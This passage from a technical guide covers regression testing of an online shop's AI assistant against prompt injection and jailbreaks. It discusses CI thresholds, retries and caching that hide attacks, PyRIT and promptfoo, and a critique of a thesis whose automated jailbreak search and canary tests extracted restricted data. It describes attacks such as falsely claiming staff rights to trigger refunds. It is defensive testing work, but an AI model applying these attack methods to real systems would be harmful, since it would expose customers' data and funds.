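A single pass rate for the whole suite is a bad rule for accepting a build. An example in Promptfoo's CI guide accepts a build if at least 95% of its tests pass. A suite of 40 tests could meet that threshold with two failures, and one could be the refund on A's order. The example also leaves errors out of the calculation, so ten passes and 30 crashed tests would score 100%. The guide offers a stricter option that fails the build if any test fails, which suits the handler and scripted tests. Braintrust recommends blocking a change if any safety-critical case starts failing again.

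Some findings will describe harm the shop is willing to accept, such as an occasional rude reply. The OWASP AI Exchange advises removing the attacks behind these findings from the test set but keeping them for when circumstances change. For example, a rude reply in a private chat may become less acceptable if the shop lets its assistant answer customers in public. Each accepted risk should have a named owner and a review date.

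#### Pinning and recording versions

Many providers offer a dated model name, which refers to one version, and a general name, which moves to newer versions. The shop should use the dated name in production and in the tests. It should also record the model name returned in each response, because a gateway may have sent the request to a different model.

Each result needs to include enough information for somebody to repeat the test, including the code version, system prompt, tool definitions, sampling settings, and framework and gateway versions. Promptfoo lets testers tag a run with details such as the code version and CI run number.

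The test tool needs a fixed version too. Many commands in the CI guide download the latest promptfoo each time. If a new release changes how a grader works, the attack success rate may move even though the shop hasn't changed.

The provider can change its serving software without changing a dated model name, which is another reason to run the small live set daily. When the provider announces that it will withdraw a version, the team should test the replacement alongside it while both are still available.

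### Unstable tests, cost and side effects

CI systems often retry failed tests, which is useful when a slow network causes the failure but dangerous in a security suite. The *Test Retries* documentation for Cypress, a browser-testing tool, describes a setting with two retries, which gives a test three attempts before Cypress marks it as failed. Suppose an attack works in 20% of runs. The test would fail only if the attack worked in all three attempts, which has a 0.2³, or 0.8%, chance of happening, so the test would almost always pass. If one successful attack were enough to fail the test, three attempts would catch it 49% of the time.

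Datadog's *Auto Test Retries* describes a feature that retries a failing test up to five times by default. If one clean run is enough to pass, even an attack that works half the time would fail the test only 1.6% of the time, so retries should be off for every attack test. If a handler test gives different results on the same code, somebody has to find out whether the cause is leftover data or a real flaw that lets simultaneous refunds through.

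Network errors still need separate treatment. Jannawar explains that when an automated search sends requests faster than the target accepts them, the target returns errors that the scoring code can't distinguish from failed attacks. An effective attack may then receive a low score and be dropped from the search. Tests should record a timeout or rate-limit error as inconclusive and repeat only that run.

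A cache can make a test pass without contacting the application. According to Promptfoo's *Caching*, promptfoo keeps successful responses for 14 days by default and identifies web requests by details such as their address, headers and body. Removing an ownership check from the application changes none of these details, so promptfoo could return a refusal cached before the check was removed. Each repeat of a test has its own cache entry, but rerunning the whole evaluation can reuse all of them. Security tests should always use the `--no-cache` option, which makes every run contact the model.

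Live tests can become expensive. Suppose the shop has 40 attack texts and runs each one 25 times, with three model calls per conversation and 5,000 input tokens per call. The total is

40 × 25 × 3 × 5,000 = 15,000,000 tokens,

which costs $45 at the earlier assumed price of $3 per million. Running this after each of 20 changes a day would cost $900 daily. A reduced set of ten texts with five runs each costs $2.25. The shop can use the small set during development and the full set before a release.

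Every test needs its own data, or one test's refund may cause the next test to fail. Blackwell Systems' *Writing Assertions*, the documentation for a small tool for testing MCP servers, describes two ways to provide this. Each test can get a fresh copy of the test files, or it can run in a new container, an isolated environment discarded afterwards. The shop's live tests also need a fake payment service, a test mail server and a network that blocks all other destinations, because a real model may make a call that the tester didn't expect.

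Test results can help an attacker. Jannawar compares stored logs to a playbook of attacks that already work on the system, and recommends encrypting reports and restricting access to them. The thesis also warns testers to remove canaries from a retrieval collection before the system returns to production, because a customer might otherwise receive one.

Automatic redaction may not remove all sensitive data from traces. Promptfoo's *Tracing* explains that the setting for removing sensitive values doesn't cover records created by promptfoo's built-in model connections, so their request and response text can remain in the local database. The default retention period of 30 days applies only if the configuration includes a storage section; otherwise, promptfoo keeps the traces indefinitely.

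### What the testing tools can see

The handler and scripted tests need only an ordinary test framework. Dedicated tools are more useful for live tests and open-ended searches. PyRIT, which Quarkslab used in its exercise, and promptfoo have different strengths:

| | PyRIT | promptfoo |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainer | Microsoft's AI Red Team and outside contributors | Promptfoo's team, with OpenAI's backing |
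| Sends | Prompts from datasets, often reworded or converted to another format, in one or several turns | Written or generated attacks, through an API, a browser, custom code or directly to a model |
| Observes | Replies and the stored conversation | Replies and, with tracing, the application's tool calls |
| Scores | True-or-false, rating, category or custom scorers | Code checks, detectors and model graders |

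Microsoft's *PyRIT* describes a command-line scanner, a graphical interface and a Python framework. *PyRIT Scanner* recommends the command-line version for CI and lists ready-made tests for jailbreaks, leaks and other problems. PyRIT can also send text to targets other than models. In Microsoft's documentation, an attack can write to a storage account that another target reads later, which allows tests of indirect injection.

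PyRIT is more limited for testing agents. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), a joint project with the OWASP AI Exchange, found that PyRIT doesn't natively model an agent's state, authorization or tool execution. Any roles and permissions in a PyRIT test are simulated. If a prompt tells the shop's assistant that B now has staff rights, the reply shows how the model reacts to the claim, but not whether `refund_order` would issue the refund. To check that, the tester would have to write a custom scorer that reads the refund ledger.

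The evaluation came out in June 2026. *PyRIT*, a page by the consultancy Rubinlake, dates version 1.0 of the tool to July, so a tester should check whether the limits still apply. Microsoft also has a hosted AI Red Teaming Agent, which can test for prompt injection, prohibited actions and leaks of sensitive data, according to a Microsoft blog post (2025).

Promptfoo can check which tools an agent ran, with which arguments and in what order, if the application sends it a trace, a timed record of the steps behind a reply. However, a trace contains only what the application records. If a faulty handler pays a refund without recording the step, the refund won't appear in the trace, so the oracle still has to read the ledger.

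By default, promptfoo continues without traces if the trace receiver can't start, so a test that searches for forbidden calls may have nothing to search. The option `failOnReceiverStartFailure` stops the evaluation instead. Promptfoo also cuts off its own records of requests and responses at 4 KB by default, so a canary near the end of a long context would be missing.

According to Promptfoo's description of its architecture, the tool requests its generated attacks from a cloud service. A team with a confidential application should check what those requests contain.

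Promptfoo's ownership may also matter to some users. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it would acquire the company and continue the open-source project. OpenAI's *Red teaming* recommends promptfoo for open-source testing and offers enterprise customers a managed service. A team that uses promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with a competitor's should score as many tests as possible with code. If it needs a model grader, using one from a third company would avoid a conflict of interest.

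Other open-source options include garak, a vulnerability scanner for language models; Spikee, a kit for testing prompt injection; and Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for evaluating models and agents. Before choosing one, the tester should try the refund case on it. A suitable tool has to send the message through the shop's real chat endpoint, record the attempted call and let test code read the ledger.

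### One automated suite, measured on three targets

Jannawar built an automated suite called AegisLLM and tested it on three systems made for the purpose. The first was a chatbot with basic safety instructions, the second had a stronger system prompt, and the third added retrieval from a collection that included restricted documents. The suite contained 279 attack prompts from hacking competitions, an industry red-teaming contest and published research. GPT-4o classified each attack as successful, possibly successful or failed.

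The thesis reports success or possible success for 39.8% of prompts on the basic chatbot, 13.6% on the strengthened one and 20.1% on the one with retrieval. These figures are hard to compare because the first two count 82 retrieval prompts that the suite didn't run on those systems. Without those prompts, the rates are 56% (111 of 197) for the basic chatbot and 19% (38 of 197) for the strengthened one. The labels for the retrieval system cover only 99 responses, so its overall rate is unclear. The thesis also calls the table "expected" detection rates and describes several other results as expectations, so it is hard to tell how much of the chapter reports finished measurements.

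If the counts are right, the stronger system prompt helped considerably but did not solve the problem. Successful attempts to extract sensitive data fell from 24 of 52 to four, while successful disguised and encoded attacks fell only from 17 of 25 to nine. Four of the ten canaries planted in the retrieval system's restricted documents appeared in replies, which is stronger evidence of a leak than a grader's opinion.

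Jannawar also tested a search program that starts with known jailbreaks and has GPT-4o rewrite the most promising ones. The program reported a breakthrough on all three systems, after three, five and four rounds. Jannawar concludes that the search found weaknesses that the fixed prompts could not. The tables don't establish this, because the fixed prompts had already succeeded on every system and Jannawar ran only one search on each. Jannawar mentions other targets that resisted every fixed prompt but gives no table of results for them.

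The definition of a breakthrough is also too loose. The program adds up six automatic scores and counts any total of at least 0.85 out of 1 as a breakthrough. A long reply that contains the expected keywords, several strings that look like passwords and no refusal phrase could score 0.80. Half marks for novelty would raise that to 0.85, so the reply would count even if the model had invented every password.

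Human reviewers agreed with the grader on 94.5% of 91 responses. According to the thesis, no successful attack was confused with a failed one, but its notes describe two responses that the grader marked as successful and a reviewer marked as failed. The grader can still be useful, but this contradiction shows why a suite should keep the disputed responses as well as the agreement rate.

The suite's largest gap for the shop is that it checks only replies. Jannawar acknowledges that detecting unauthorized actions requires a working agent with logged tool calls.

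### Does a suite only stop yesterday's attacks?

A suite built from past findings may show only that the shop can withstand attacks it already knows. Promptfoo's *Retry Strategy*, for example, describes a feature that adds earlier successful attacks on the same target to a new scan. The feature selects a limited number from a local database, so it may leave out an important case, and a temporary CI machine may have no stored attacks at all. Cases that must never fail again therefore belong in the shop's code repository.

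The objection mostly doesn't apply to handler and scripted tests, because they don't depend on the attacker's wording. `test_refund_through_chat` covers every message that could lead the model to make that call, including messages nobody has written yet. This is the best reason to reduce a finding to the outcome that must not happen and test for that outcome in code wherever possible.

It is much stronger against live tests, because attackers can adapt their wording. In Jannawar's retrieval tests, for example, four of ten targeted prompts succeeded. After seeing some of the results, Jannawar wrote ten improved prompts, and seven succeeded. With so few prompts, a difference this large would occur by chance about 37% of the time, but a real attacker would follow the same procedure.

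Held-out cases help detect fixes that depend on the wording of known attacks. Somebody who doesn't write the system prompt keeps a third of the attack texts private and runs them only before a release. If the known texts succeed in 1% of runs and the held-out texts in 8%, the fix probably depends on the known wording. Once a developer has read a held-out text to diagnose a failure, that text moves to the ordinary set and a new one replaces it.

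The ordinary set also needs new material. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends reviewing the attacks and their detection methods as techniques and circumstances change. Every three months, the shop can replace a quarter of its live texts with material from open-ended searches and newly published techniques, keeping each test's forbidden outcome the same. It can move older texts to a monthly run, since an old attack may work on a new model.

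A regression suite cannot catch an outcome that nobody thought to forbid, so the team should list the forbidden outcomes for each new tool before customers can use it. For a tool that changes a delivery address, these might include changing another customer's address, redirecting a parcel after an unverified request, and revealing the old address in the reply. The team can write a handler or scripted test for each outcome before anyone has found an attack.
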